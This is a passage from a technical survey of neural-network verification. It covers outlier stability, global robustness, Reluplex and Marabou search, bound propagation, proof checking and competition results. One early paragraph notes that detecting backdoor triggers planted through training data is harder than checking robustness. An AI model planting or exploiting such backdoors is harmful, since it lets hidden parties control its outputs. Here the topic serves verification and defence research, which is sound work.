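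Determining whether a single faulty value of feature j changes the label of every record appears to be harder. This question has the form "there is a value such that, for all records, ...", while the solver's queries contain only "there is". Wurm studies the same form in backdoor triggers, which are patterns that someone plants through the training data to control a network's answers. When the trigger comes from a finite set of values, detecting it is one complexity level above checking robustness. No procedure can reduce this problem to a manageable number of robustness queries unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

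### Classifiers trained to be stable

Chen and colleagues studied stability to defend against attackers rather than faulty sensors. A spammer can change the number of hashtags in a post at almost no cost, so a spam detector shouldn't depend on it too heavily. They call such features low-cost and allow them to take any value, which gives the same formula as for an outlier. They also restrict the range of some features. The length of an account name counts as low-cost only from five characters up, because accounts with shorter names sold for about five times as much on an underground forum.

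Chen and colleagues' classifiers are collections of rules, not neural networks. One rule for detecting websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency subtracts 1.99 from a site's score if the site runs at most one background worker and doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code. The classifier labels a site malicious if its total score is 0 or more. To check stability, Chen and colleagues write the rules as an integer linear program with a duplicate of every variable, as in the two-copy encoding.

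The check is part of training. In one example, the solver finds that for an account with 2,000 followers, changing the share of posts with links from 0.9 to 0.223 moves the score by 1.31, above the limit of 1. The procedure adds a constraint that these two scores may differ by at most 1, trains the classifier further and runs the solver again, repeating these steps until no counterexample remains. It reports failure if the accumulated constraints contradict each other, but any classifier it returns has been proved stable.

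The table compares the results with those of XGBoost, a standard program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each cell gives the share of malicious cases the classifier caught, followed by its false-positive rate.

| Task | Stable features | Limit c | XGBoost | Stable classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency-mining sites | all 7 | 0.1 | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Spam accounts | 8 of 15 | 8 | 87.0% / 2.3% | 86.0% / 2.1% |
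| Spam links | 4 of 25 | 8 | 99.0% / 1.5% | 92.9% / 3.3% |

Enforcing stability did not reduce performance on the first task, but reduced it slightly on the second and considerably on the third, where the number of missed spam links rose sevenfold. Training also took much longer, with median times of 25 minutes, 29 hours and three days across all the properties studied, compared with about one minute for XGBoost. None of the ordinary models was stable, including the neural networks, for which an automated attack found counterexamples on all three tasks.

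A classifier can meet the definition of stability with a limit of 8 and still change its label. The sigmoid function, the usual way to convert a score F into a probability, gives the probability of being malicious as 1/(1 + e^(−F)). A change of 8 can take the score from 4 to −4, which lowers the probability from 98 percent to 2 percent. A limit of 0.1 allows the probability to move by at most 2.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also tried tighter limits for spam accounts. At c = 2, the share of spam accounts caught fell to 83.3 percent and the false-positive rate rose to 2.9 percent.

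A separate property, called high confidence, requires that if the classifier considers an input malicious with a probability of at least 98 percent, no change to the low-cost features may turn the label to benign. A probability of 98 percent corresponds to a score of about 3.9, so the property holds if the score never falls by more than that. This explains why the spam classifiers trained for high confidence also passed the stability check with c = 8, while those trained only for stability failed the high-confidence check.

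Removing unreliable features is a simpler way to achieve stability. When Chen and colleagues did this for spam links, the share of spam caught dropped to 79.9 percent. Their high-confidence classifier, which kept the features but limited their influence, caught 97.6 percent, although its false-positive rate was 5.4 percent. For sensors that are usually right but occasionally very wrong, this suggests limiting a feature's influence before considering dropping it.

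These results don't transfer directly to ReLU networks. A collection of rules has a finite number of possible scores, so Chen and colleagues can require stability over all real numbers. A ReLU network's output eventually changes by more than any fixed tolerance as the input becomes more extreme, unless the output is flat after its last bend. The domain D therefore needs finite limits, such as the sensor's transmission range.

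### Stability everywhere or only near the data

Chen and colleagues require stability for all inputs because the data changes. If 90 percent of test inputs pass a local robustness check, that figure applies to future inputs only if they resemble the test set. In security they often don't, and an attacker can choose inputs that differ.

Calzavara and colleagues share the worry about test sets. In their example, a decision tree is robust on 70 percent of one test set and 40 percent of another, although the two sets are nearly identical, because the second happens to have more points near the tree's decision boundaries. They propose resilience, a less sweeping property than global stability. A classifier is resilient on an input if it is robust on that input and stable on every input in a small neighbourhood around it. In the example, resilience is 40 percent for both test sets.

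A property that ignores the data distribution can be too strict. It covers inputs that never occur, such as a three-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms, and a single unrealistic pair of inputs is enough to refute it. It may also forbid a feature from having a legitimate influence. The ACAS Xu networks should advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is far away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Distance alone can rightly change the advice, so a network that gave the same advice at every distance would be useless. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their spam detectors by requiring stability only for low-cost features.

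On the other hand, an outlier is a value that the data rarely or never contains, so a property that covers only likely inputs would exclude the errors it is meant to address. But this argument applies only to the faulty feature and gives no reason to let the patient's age and weight take arbitrary values too. Single-feature stability with noise fits the problem better because it ignores the data for feature j but keeps the other features close to a real record.

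If the network's prediction for that record is correct, a proof of this kind also establishes a form of resilience. The network assigns the same label to every input in the thin, long box, so every neighbour of the record within that box remains stable when feature j changes. The query needs just one copy of the network, but each proof covers only the surroundings of one record.

### Exempting uncertain predictions

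Global properties are extremely strict when applied to labels. If any two inputs within a small distance ε of each other must have the same label, then every input in a connected domain must have the same label, because a chain of such steps can link any two points. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that only degenerate networks satisfy the plain definition. Similarly, if changing a free feature j never changes the label, the label doesn't depend on that feature.

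One solution is to let the classifier abstain. Calzavara and colleagues describe how to convert any classifier into one that returns its label inside a region where an analysis has proved it stable, and "no reliable prediction" everywhere else.

Athavale and colleagues keep the classifier as it is and change the property. They ignore pairs of inputs for which the network is unsure about both:

if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every i and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

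Here conf is the network's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, and κ is a threshold. Each feature has its own limit ε_i, so a user can make ε_j as wide as the sensor's range and set the other limits to zero or to the ordinary measurement error.

With two classes, the confidence condition is linear, because the confidence exceeds κ exactly when one score leads the other by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), about 1.1 for κ = 0.75. With more classes, the softmax function is harder to express, and Athavale and colleagues approximate it with straight segments in Marabou. For n classes, the approximated confidence can be off by about (n − 2)/(√(n−1) + 1)², or 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. They limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

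Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons. On a credit-risk classifier, a binary search over κ took 45 seconds and found the network globally robust above a confidence of 0.75. The proofs held even for the largest input distances they tried, which calls for some caution because, if the permitted distance is wide enough to connect any two inputs, the property can hold only if the network assigns a single label or its confidence never exceeds κ. They acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass without being robust in any useful sense. Using the solver to check whether confidence exceeds κ for any input would detect this.

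Their fairness tests come closer to the outlier case. They let a sensitive attribute take any other value while the remaining features stay within their limits, which is a global query with one free feature and noise on the rest. For a network trained on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, changing the recorded ethnicity could flip a prediction made with a confidence of 0.969. The solver proved that no such flip was possible above 0.999, but the proof took 171 minutes even though the network is small. Whether a flip is possible between these two values is unknown.

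The exemption is less useful for extreme values than for small changes. Confidence is usually low near a decision boundary, so a change of label there is exempt. Far from the data, the scores change linearly with the input value. Unless the top two scores have the same slope, the gap between them grows and confidence approaches 100 percent, even for a nonsensical reading. Under the definition of Athavale and colleagues, either input of a pair can be the confident one, so an outlier with a confident wrong label counts as a violation even if the network had low confidence on the correct record.

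To excuse such cases, one can treat the two inputs differently. The first input, x, must lie within the usual ranges and have a confidence above κ. The second, x′, differs from x only in feature j, which may take any value a fault could produce. The high-confidence property of Chen and colleagues is similarly one-sided, since only the original input must be classified as malicious with high confidence. The two-copy encoding can express this directly because each copy has its own limits for x_j.

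## How Reluplex and its successors decide the question

A solver could answer any of these queries by checking each on-off combination with a standard algorithm for linear constraints, which can determine whether any permitted input meets the forbidden condition. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of this work by fixing a ReLU as on or off only when it has to. Its successors avoid even more by computing better bounds and recording which combinations have already failed.

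### Variables, equations and bounds

Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, one for the weighted sum before the ReLU and one for the value after it. In the small network from the previous section, z₁ and h₁ belong to the first neuron, and z₂ and h₂ to the second. The network then consists of three equations,

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2

y = h₁ − 0.9 · h₂

and two ReLU pairs, (z₁, h₁) and (z₂, h₂), in which h must equal max(0, z).

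The first query limits x₁ to between −1 and 5 and sets x₂ to 0. The values h₁ and h₂ cannot be negative, while z₁ and z₂ have no bounds yet. The solver checks the two halves of the forbidden condition one at a time. For the upper half, y > 2.4, it uses the bound y ≥ 2.4.

Apart from the two ReLU pairs, this is a system of linear constraints, which the simplex algorithm can solve. Reluplex therefore runs simplex on the equations and bounds, and temporarily allows the ReLU pairs to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

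### Repairing broken bounds

Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds, and the algorithm fixes the violations one by one. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. In an update, the algorithm changes a non-basic variable directly and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. To change a basic variable, it first performs a pivot, which rearranges the equation so that the variable trades places with a non-basic one.

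Suppose the search starts with x₁, h₁ and h₂ at 0. Then z₁ is 0, z₂ is −2 and y is 0, which is below its lower bound of 2.4. In the third equation, y rises if h₁ rises or h₂ falls. Since h₂ is already at its lower bound, h₁ has to rise. A pivot rewrites the equation as h₁ = y + 0.9 · h₂, and an update sets y to 2.4, which raises h₁ to 2.4 and satisfies all the bounds.

If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it, the linear constraints contradict each other and that linear problem is UNSAT.

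### Repairing ReLU pairs and splitting

In the trial values above, z₁ is 0 but h₁ is 2.4, so the first ReLU pair is broken. Reluplex can repair it by changing either variable to match the other. It might raise z₁ to 2.4, which also raises x₁ to 2.4 and z₂ to 0.4. That breaks the second pair, because h₂ is still 0. Raising h₂ to 0.4 repairs the second pair but also raises h₁ to 2.76, which breaks the first pair again.

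Some queries need only a few such repairs. Katz and colleagues work through the toy query from the first section, in which the output must lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, adjusts the first neuron and then x to match, and finally sets the second neuron's weighted sum to −0.5. After three pivots, every constraint holds, and x = 0.5 is the counterexample.

The repairs in the running example never finish. Each round replaces x₁ with 0.6 + 0.9x₁, which gives 2.4, 2.76, 3.08, 3.38, 3.64 and so on. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 6, so the sequence approaches 6 but never reaches it. If x₁ has an upper bound of 5, the repairs eventually violate that bound too.

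Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the query when a pair reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. A split on the first neuron creates two smaller queries:

- off: z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0
- on: z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁

In the first case, y equals −0.9 · h₂, which cannot be positive, so y ≥ 2.4 is impossible. In the second, the first pair is now a linear equation, but repairs involving the second neuron could still repeat in a cycle.

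### Tightening bounds

The solver can also derive new bounds from the equations. A basic variable takes its smallest possible value when every variable with a positive coefficient in its equation is at its lower bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper bound. It takes its largest possible value when these bounds are swapped.

Applied to h₁ = y + 0.9 · h₂, this rule gives h₁ ≥ 2.4. With the first neuron on, x₁ must then be at least 2.4, so z₂ is at least 0.4 and the second neuron is on as well. No ReLU is left to decide, and the output is

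y = x₁ − 0.9(x₁ − 2) = 0.1x₁ + 1.8.

For x₁ up to 5 this is at most 2.3, so the upper half of the query is UNSAT. The lower half, y ≤ −0.4, is also UNSAT because it would require h₂ to be at least 0.44, which again switches both neurons on and makes y at least 2.04. The network is therefore stable for x₁ from −1 to 5 with a tolerance of 1.4.

The second query allows x₁ up to 10, and its answer is SAT. Every x₁ above 6 is a counterexample; for instance, x₁ = 10 gives y = 2.8. A solver might also return x₁ = 6, where y exactly equals the threshold of 2.4. A query with y ≥ 2.41 would exclude this tie.

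The bound h₁ ≥ 2.4 already holds before the split, so the neuron is on. A solver that tightens bounds early enough can answer both queries without splitting. On the much larger ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was enough for bound tightening to settle the rest.

The solver can also use contradictory bounds to determine how far to backtrack. If it finds, after eight nested splits, that a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the cause may be the fifth split. In that case, the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits at once instead of trying their alternatives.

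### Why the problem is NP-complete

None of these techniques guarantees a short search. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, and verification queries are in NP because running the network once confirms a counterexample. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

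Katz and colleagues proved NP-completeness by turning a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three statements joined by "or", such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. In the network, each logical variable becomes a feature with the value 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause needs one ReLU:

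1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

This expression is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the results for all clauses, and the query is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

Features are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values such as 0.5. The 2017 paper adds the term max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each feature x, where ε is a very small number, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This doesn't work, because the term is 0 at x = 0.5. The query can instead require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero, which between 0 and 1 happens only at the two ends. The theorem still holds, and Isac also credits a 2021 proof by Sälzer and Lange.

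The construction uses a separate free feature for every logical variable, so it doesn't by itself show that queries with one or two free features are hard. In practice, the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, because only they may need a split. A neuron is unstable if its weighted sum can be either negative or positive within the permitted input range.

Lazy splitting helps because many unstable neurons do not matter for a given query. One ACAS Xu property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Proving it for 41 networks took 1.52 million splits, about 37,000 per network, and the longest chain of nested splits averaged 47 out of a possible 300. Two properties about an aircraft directly ahead needed only about 1,240 and 570 splits per network. The commercial optimiser in the 2017 comparison lacked this advantage. According to its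 logs, it was quick when it could avoid splitting and timed out otherwise.

### The robustness experiment of 2017

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to produce some of the first complete robustness proofs on a network of this size. They chose five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network and five radii δ, and asked whether the advice could change if each of the five features moved by up to δ. The table gives the answers and times for three of the inputs.

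| Radius δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 s | UNSAT, 1 s | UNSAT, 6 s |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 s | UNSAT, 53 s | UNSAT, 221 s |
| 0.05 | SAT, 24 s | UNSAT, 99 s | UNSAT, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 s | UNSAT, 436 s | UNSAT, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 s | UNSAT, 863 s | UNSAT, 14,560 s |

Point 2 was robust at every radius tested. Like point 1, point 4 had a largest safe radius between 0.025 and 0.05. Five more queries, chosen by binary search, would locate that radius to within 0.001. Proof times varied widely on the same network. At radius 0.1, the proof took four hours for point 5 and less than 15 minutes for point 3.

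The same search works for an outlier if the user varies the upper limit of the free feature instead of a radius. In the running example, a limit of 5 is safe and 10 is not. The midpoint, 7.5, gives SAT, and so does 6.25. The next two midpoints, 5.625 and 5.9375, give UNSAT, so after four queries the largest safe limit lies between 5.9375 and 6.25. The exact limit is 6, so an engineer could have the system reject readings above 6.

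### Bounding the output before searching

Reluplex derives its bounds from the simplex equations as the search proceeds. Newer solvers first push the input ranges through the network, layer by layer, to calculate how far the output can move. This is called bound propagation. If the resulting bounds exclude the forbidden condition, the solver doesn't need to search. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes three versions of bound propagation, and the running example shows how they differ.

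The simplest version uses plain intervals. When x₁ runs from −1 to 5, z₁ has the same range, so h₁ lies between 0 and 5. The second weighted sum runs from −3 to 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The upper bound on y is then 5 − 0.9 · 0 = 5, above the limit of 2.4. This bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 5, which requires x₁ = 5, with h₂ = 0, which requires x₁ to be at most 2.

A relaxation keeps track of how both neurons depend on x₁. If the weighted sum z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, the true graph of the ReLU has a bend at zero. The relaxation replaces it with the triangle around it:

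h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the first neuron, the upper side of the triangle is h₁ ≤ 5(x₁ + 1)/6. Together with the two lower sides for h₂, it gives

y ≤ 5(x₁ + 1)/6 − 0.9 · max(0, x₁ − 2),

which is largest at x₁ = 2, where it equals 2.5. That is much better than 5 but still above 2.4. The remaining error comes from the first neuron, since the triangle permits h₁ = 2.5 at a point where the real neuron returns 2.

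Solving a linear program with all the triangles is slow for large networks. The method known as DeepPoly or CROWN is faster because it keeps only one lower line per neuron, h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. For the second neuron, α = 0 gives a bound of 5 and α = 1 gives 2.7. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. The best slope here is 25/27, which gives 2.5, the same bound as the full triangles.

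None of these bounds proves stability, so the solver has to split on the first neuron. If the first neuron is off, x₁ is at most 0, the second neuron is off too, and y is 0. If the first neuron is on, h₁ equals x₁ exactly, and the triangle for h₂ gives y ≤ 0.1x₁ + 1.8 ≤ 2.3. The network reaches 2.3 at x₁ = 5, so this is the true maximum, and the answer is UNSAT. The split also settles the lower half of the query by raising the relaxation's lower bound from −0.45, which was below the limit of −0.4, to 0.

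This calculation moves only from inputs to outputs and never uses the condition y ≥ 2.4, so it needs a split that backward reasoning avoids. It is fast because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) can carry out for many subproblems at once. Most leading verifiers now use this combination of bounds and splits, which is called branch and bound.

### What changed in Marabou 2.0

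Marabou 2.0 replaced Reluplex with a search procedure called DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up the errors in all the ReLU pairs and tries to reduce the total to zero, while a linear solver keeps the trial values inside the relaxation. Reluplex instead repairs the pairs one at a time. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI is consistently faster than Reluplex and provably converges to a counterexample if one exists.

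For the running example with x₁ up to 5, the smallest possible total is 0.25, at x₁ = 3.5, where y ≥ 2.4 requires h₁ to be 3.75 instead of 3.5. A total above zero at one point doesn't rule out a counterexample elsewhere, so the solver still has to split. It splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. With x₁ up to 10, the total falls to zero as soon as x₁ reaches 6, and the search ends.

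Bound propagation runs again whenever the search reaches a new state, and the search then uses the new bounds. Marabou 2.0 offers seven kinds of bound propagation, from plain intervals to exact but slow optimisation, and uses DeepPoly by default. It also gives each neuron a third variable, a = h − z, which cannot be negative. Setting the upper bound of a to 0 switches the neuron on, so a split changes only the bounds, not the equations. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this change and found that it cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

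Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. For networks with at most ten features, it does this by splitting the input ranges by default, which suits a query with one wide range. Splitting the range from −1 to 5 at its midpoint, 2, makes the running example easy. In the lower half, the second neuron is off and y is at most 2. In the upper half, both neurons are on and y is at most 2.3.

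Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a time limit of one hour. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These figures don't show how Marabou compares with other tools.

### Proofs that another program can check

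A SAT answer is easy to confirm by running the network on the counterexample. But an UNSAT answer requires trusting a large program that calculates with rounded numbers, so Marabou can produce a proof of UNSAT for a separate program to check.

The proof follows the splits and, for each final subquery, lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. In the running example, if the first neuron is on, the constraints include y = x₁ − 0.9 · h₂ and h₂ ≥ x₁ − 2. Multiplying the second by 0.9 and adding it to the first gives y ≤ 0.1x₁ + 1.8, so y is at most 2.3, which contradicts the constraint y ≥ 2.4. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every contradictory set of linear constraints.

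Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Together, the proofs contained more than 1.46 million final subqueries. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of these, and a general-purpose logic solver confirmed the rest.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) also uses the proofs to speed up the search. Suppose the solver has fixed neurons 4 and 17 as on and neurons 9 and 20 as off, then reaches a contradiction. If the multipliers involve only the bounds from neurons 9 and 20, the other two decisions were irrelevant. The solver can then record a rule, called a conflict clause, that neuron 9 or neuron 20 must be on. This eliminates a quarter of all on-off combinations. PICID passes the clauses to CaDiCaL, a solver for purely logical problems, and uses Marabou for the arithmetic. It writes its proofs in a standard format, so an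 independent checker with exact arithmetic can read them.

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Across four benchmarks, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast on UNSAT queries. On SAT queries, it ranged from a third slower to 2.9 times as fast. With 16 processor cores, it was 4 to 10.2 times as fast on UNSAT queries and 2.3 to 7.8 times as fast on SAT queries. The table shows the results for 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 90 minutes each. NeuralSAT is a competing verifier that can also produce proofs.

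| Solver | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Proofs fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with standard proofs | 40 | 82 | 82 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 94 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 58 |

NeuralSAT answered every query, and its UNSAT answers took 76 seconds on average, compared with 618 for PICID on 16 cores. But checking a NeuralSAT proof took 47 minutes on average, compared with 17 for PICID on 16 cores, and the NeuralSAT checker relies on rounded arithmetic. A user who needs an answer would choose NeuralSAT here, but PICID might be better for someone who has to give evidence to a regulator.

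The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins. For one query in another benchmark, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof for that query contained marked gaps where PICID had failed to justify a step, so a user who ran the checker would have seen a warning.

### Testing neurons in advance

The solver derives conflict clauses from subqueries it has already spent time on. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) collects similar facts before the search starts. For each unstable neuron, the method runs a quick round of bound tightening with the neuron assumed on, then another with it assumed off. If an assumption leads to a contradiction, the opposite must always hold. If an assumption forces another neuron on or off, the method stores that implication.

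In the running example, this alone settles the state of both neurons. If the first were off, y would be at most 0, which contradicts y ≥ 2.4, so it must be on. If the second were off, x₁ and y would both be at most 2, which contradicts the same bound, so it must be on too. Only the linear formula y = 0.1x₁ + 1.8 remains.

In larger networks, the stored implications form a graph that the solver checks at each new subquery. If the current on-off decisions contradict the graph, the solver can discard the subquery without calculating any bounds. The solver can also use the graph to shorten conflict clauses. If a clause includes two neurons and the state of one follows from the state of the other, the solver can drop one of them, and the shorter clause eliminates more combinations.

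Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou with PICID and allowed 20 minutes per query. The number of UNSAT answers rose from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu, from 102 to 137 on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and from 242 to 266 on a sentence classifier. Testing the neurons took 2.6 percent of the running time on ACAS Xu but 19.2 percent on the digit networks. The gains were smaller in α,β-CROWN, a GPU-based verifier that already has strong bounds, where the method added one to four UNSAT answers on each of four sets of 200 image queries.

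The method doesn't reliably help find counterexamples. On the sentence classifier, the number of SAT answers fell from 596 to 575. Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, because the method changes the order in which the solver explores the subqueries, so the solver may reach a counterexample later. α,β-CROWN looks for counterexamples with a gradient-based attack before it starts splitting, and in these tests the attack found every one that the tool reported. Searching for a counterexample before splitting also makes sense for outliers. Running the network at both ends of the free feature's range takes almost no time, and in the second query of the running example it finds the counterexample x₁ = 10.

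### Marabou and the GPU-based verifiers

Marabou placed second in the 2023 competition but was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table shows selected results from the main track of the 2026 competition, in which a tool could earn at most 2,400 points on 3,373 queries.

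| Place | Tool | Machine | Points | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | GPU | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | GPU | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | GPU | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | no GPU | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 11 | nnenum | no GPU | 489.3 | 1,378 |

The eight best tools all ran on machines with a GPU. A year earlier, PyRAT had come third without one. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

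SuperSimple, which finished ninth, was deliberately kept minimal by its developer. It looks for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, and never splits the problem into cases. It still answered 46 percent of the queries, so nearly half of the benchmark requires no search of the kind that Reluplex introduced, and the best tools differ mainly on the rest.

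GPUs explain only part of Marabou's disadvantage. Isac and colleagues ran their ACAS Xu comparison only on CPUs, and NeuralSAT still answered 25 more queries than PICID on 16 cores. They attribute the difference to NeuralSAT's use of incomplete bounding methods, which are fast but hard to turn into detailed proofs. Marabou is often fast enough for a network of a few hundred neurons, and it offers checkable proofs and flexible input constraints, but a GPU-based tool is the better choice for large image networks.

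Marabou's flexibility is also becoming more common. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of its query format that supports linear conditions relating several variables and allows several copies of the same network in one query. Ladner and colleagues report that all benchmarks in the main track were available in the new format and that the tools could read most of them. This makes it easier to use the fastest verifiers to check global stability, which involves two copies of the network.

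## What changes as the permitted range grows

In the running example, raising the upper limit of x₁ from 5 to 10 changes the answer from UNSAT to SAT. On larger networks, a wider range usually also takes longer to check, because the solver's bounds become looser and it may have to split more neurons. Once the range extends past the network's last bend, however, much of the check is simple arithmetic.

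### Looser bounds

If l and u are the bounds on an unstable neuron's weighted sum, the upper side of its triangle relaxation lies furthest above the true ReLU graph at the bend, z = 0, where the gap is

−lu/(u − l).

This is the largest error the relaxation can make for that neuron. In the running example it grows as follows:

| Permitted x₁ | Range of z₁ | Error, first neuron | Range of z₂ | Error, second neuron |
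|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 to −0.9 | 0 |
| −1 to 5 | −1 to 5 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | −3 to 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| −1 to 10 | −1 to 10 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | −3 to 8 | 24/11 ≈ 2.18 |
| −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 5 | −12 to 8 | 24/5 = 4.8 |

A local robustness query with ε = 0.1 covers the range from 0.9 to 1.1. Both neurons are stable over this range, so the solver doesn't have to relax or split either one.

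The error is always smaller than both −l and u. If only the upper limit of x₁ grows, l stays the same, so the first neuron's error stays below 1 and the second's below 3. Extending the range in both directions increases the errors much more, so it is better to split the range into two queries at the reference value, x₁ = 1. Only the first neuron is unstable between −10 and 1, with an error of 0.91, and only the second is unstable between 1 and 10, with an error of 0.89.

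The amount of error that reaches the output depends on the type of bound propagation. In this example, the true output never falls below 0. For x₁ between −1 and 5, plain intervals give a lower bound of −2.7 and triangle relaxations give −0.45. When the upper limit of x₁ is raised to 10, these bounds drop to −7.2 and −0.65. If the limit keeps rising, the interval bound falls indefinitely, while the triangle bound never goes below −0.9. In deeper networks, each layer passes its relaxed values to the next, so the errors accumulate.

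### More neurons to split

If only the free feature's value t can change, the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron is wt + c, where w is the weight on the free feature and c is a constant. The sum changes sign at t = −c/w, so the neuron is unstable if this point lies inside the permitted range. As the range grows, it keeps the switching points it already contained and may take in more. Neurons in later layers can switch several times as t grows. The verifier may need to split on each additional unstable neuron.

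The robustness experiment on ACAS Xu shows how sharply proof time can rise with the radius. At the second of their five points, Katz and colleagues needed 57 seconds to prove stability for a radius of 0.025 and 5,880 seconds, about a hundred times as long, for a radius of 0.1. But a query can also become easier if the wider range contains a violation. At the first point, Reluplex found a counterexample for 0.05 much faster than it proved stability for 0.025.

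### ACAS Xu property φ₇

The widest query in the 2017 experiments tested property φ₇, which requires that one of the ACAS Xu networks never advise a strong turn when the two aircraft will remain vertically separated for another 100 seconds. The query permits every angle and heading, any distance up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft. Reluplex timed out, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the large input domain and the particular network.

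A year later, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that splits inputs instead of neurons. ReluVal first bounds the output over the whole permitted range. If those bounds are too loose, it halves one feature's range and bounds the output on each half, repeating until it proves every piece safe or finds a counterexample. To choose a feature, it multiplies the width of each feature's range by an upper bound on how steeply the output can change with that feature, then picks the feature with the largest product. If the output only rises or only falls with a feature across a piece, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that feature's range.

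The table compares the two solvers on the six properties that each concern a single network. The widths are those of the permitted ranges for three of the five features.

| Property | Distance (feet) | Angle to intruder (radians) | Intruder's heading (radians) | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₅ | 150 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 23,213 s | 217 s |
| φ₆ | 50,000 | 4.88 | 0.005 | 220,331 s | 47 s |
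| φ₇ | 60,760 | 6.28 | 6.28 | over 86,400 s | 9,240 s |
| φ₈ | 60,760 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 43,200 s | 40 s |
| φ₉ | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 116,442 s | 15,640 s |
| φ₁₀ | 24,760 | 2.44 | 0.01 | 23,683 s | 11 s |

ReluVal finished φ₇ in about two and a half hours. It was faster than Reluplex on all six properties, although part of its advantage may come from running on many processor cores at once. Splitting inputs was only slightly faster on φ₂, which covers distant, slow intruders on 34 networks. ReluVal needed 117,243 seconds and Reluplex 123,420.

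Range width is a poor predictor of verification difficulty when the networks and properties differ. Every feature's range is at least as wide in φ₁₀ as in φ₉, yet both solvers finished φ₁₀ much sooner. A plausible reason is that φ₁₀ concerns faraway aircraft, for which the margin in favor of "clear of conflict" may be so large that even loose bounds are enough to prove the property.

Input splitting suits networks with few input features. Halving one range 20 times produces about a million pieces, but halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once produces 2⁷⁸⁴. On a classifier of handwritten digits, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by one brightness step, and 721 when it could change by two. The share then fell quickly towards zero. Timeouts also became more frequent, so some of the unproved images may have been robust. *Efficient Formal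 Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that ReluVal always timed out on such networks once the permitted change reached five steps. It also presents Neurify, which uses a tighter linear relaxation and was on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal on ACAS Xu.

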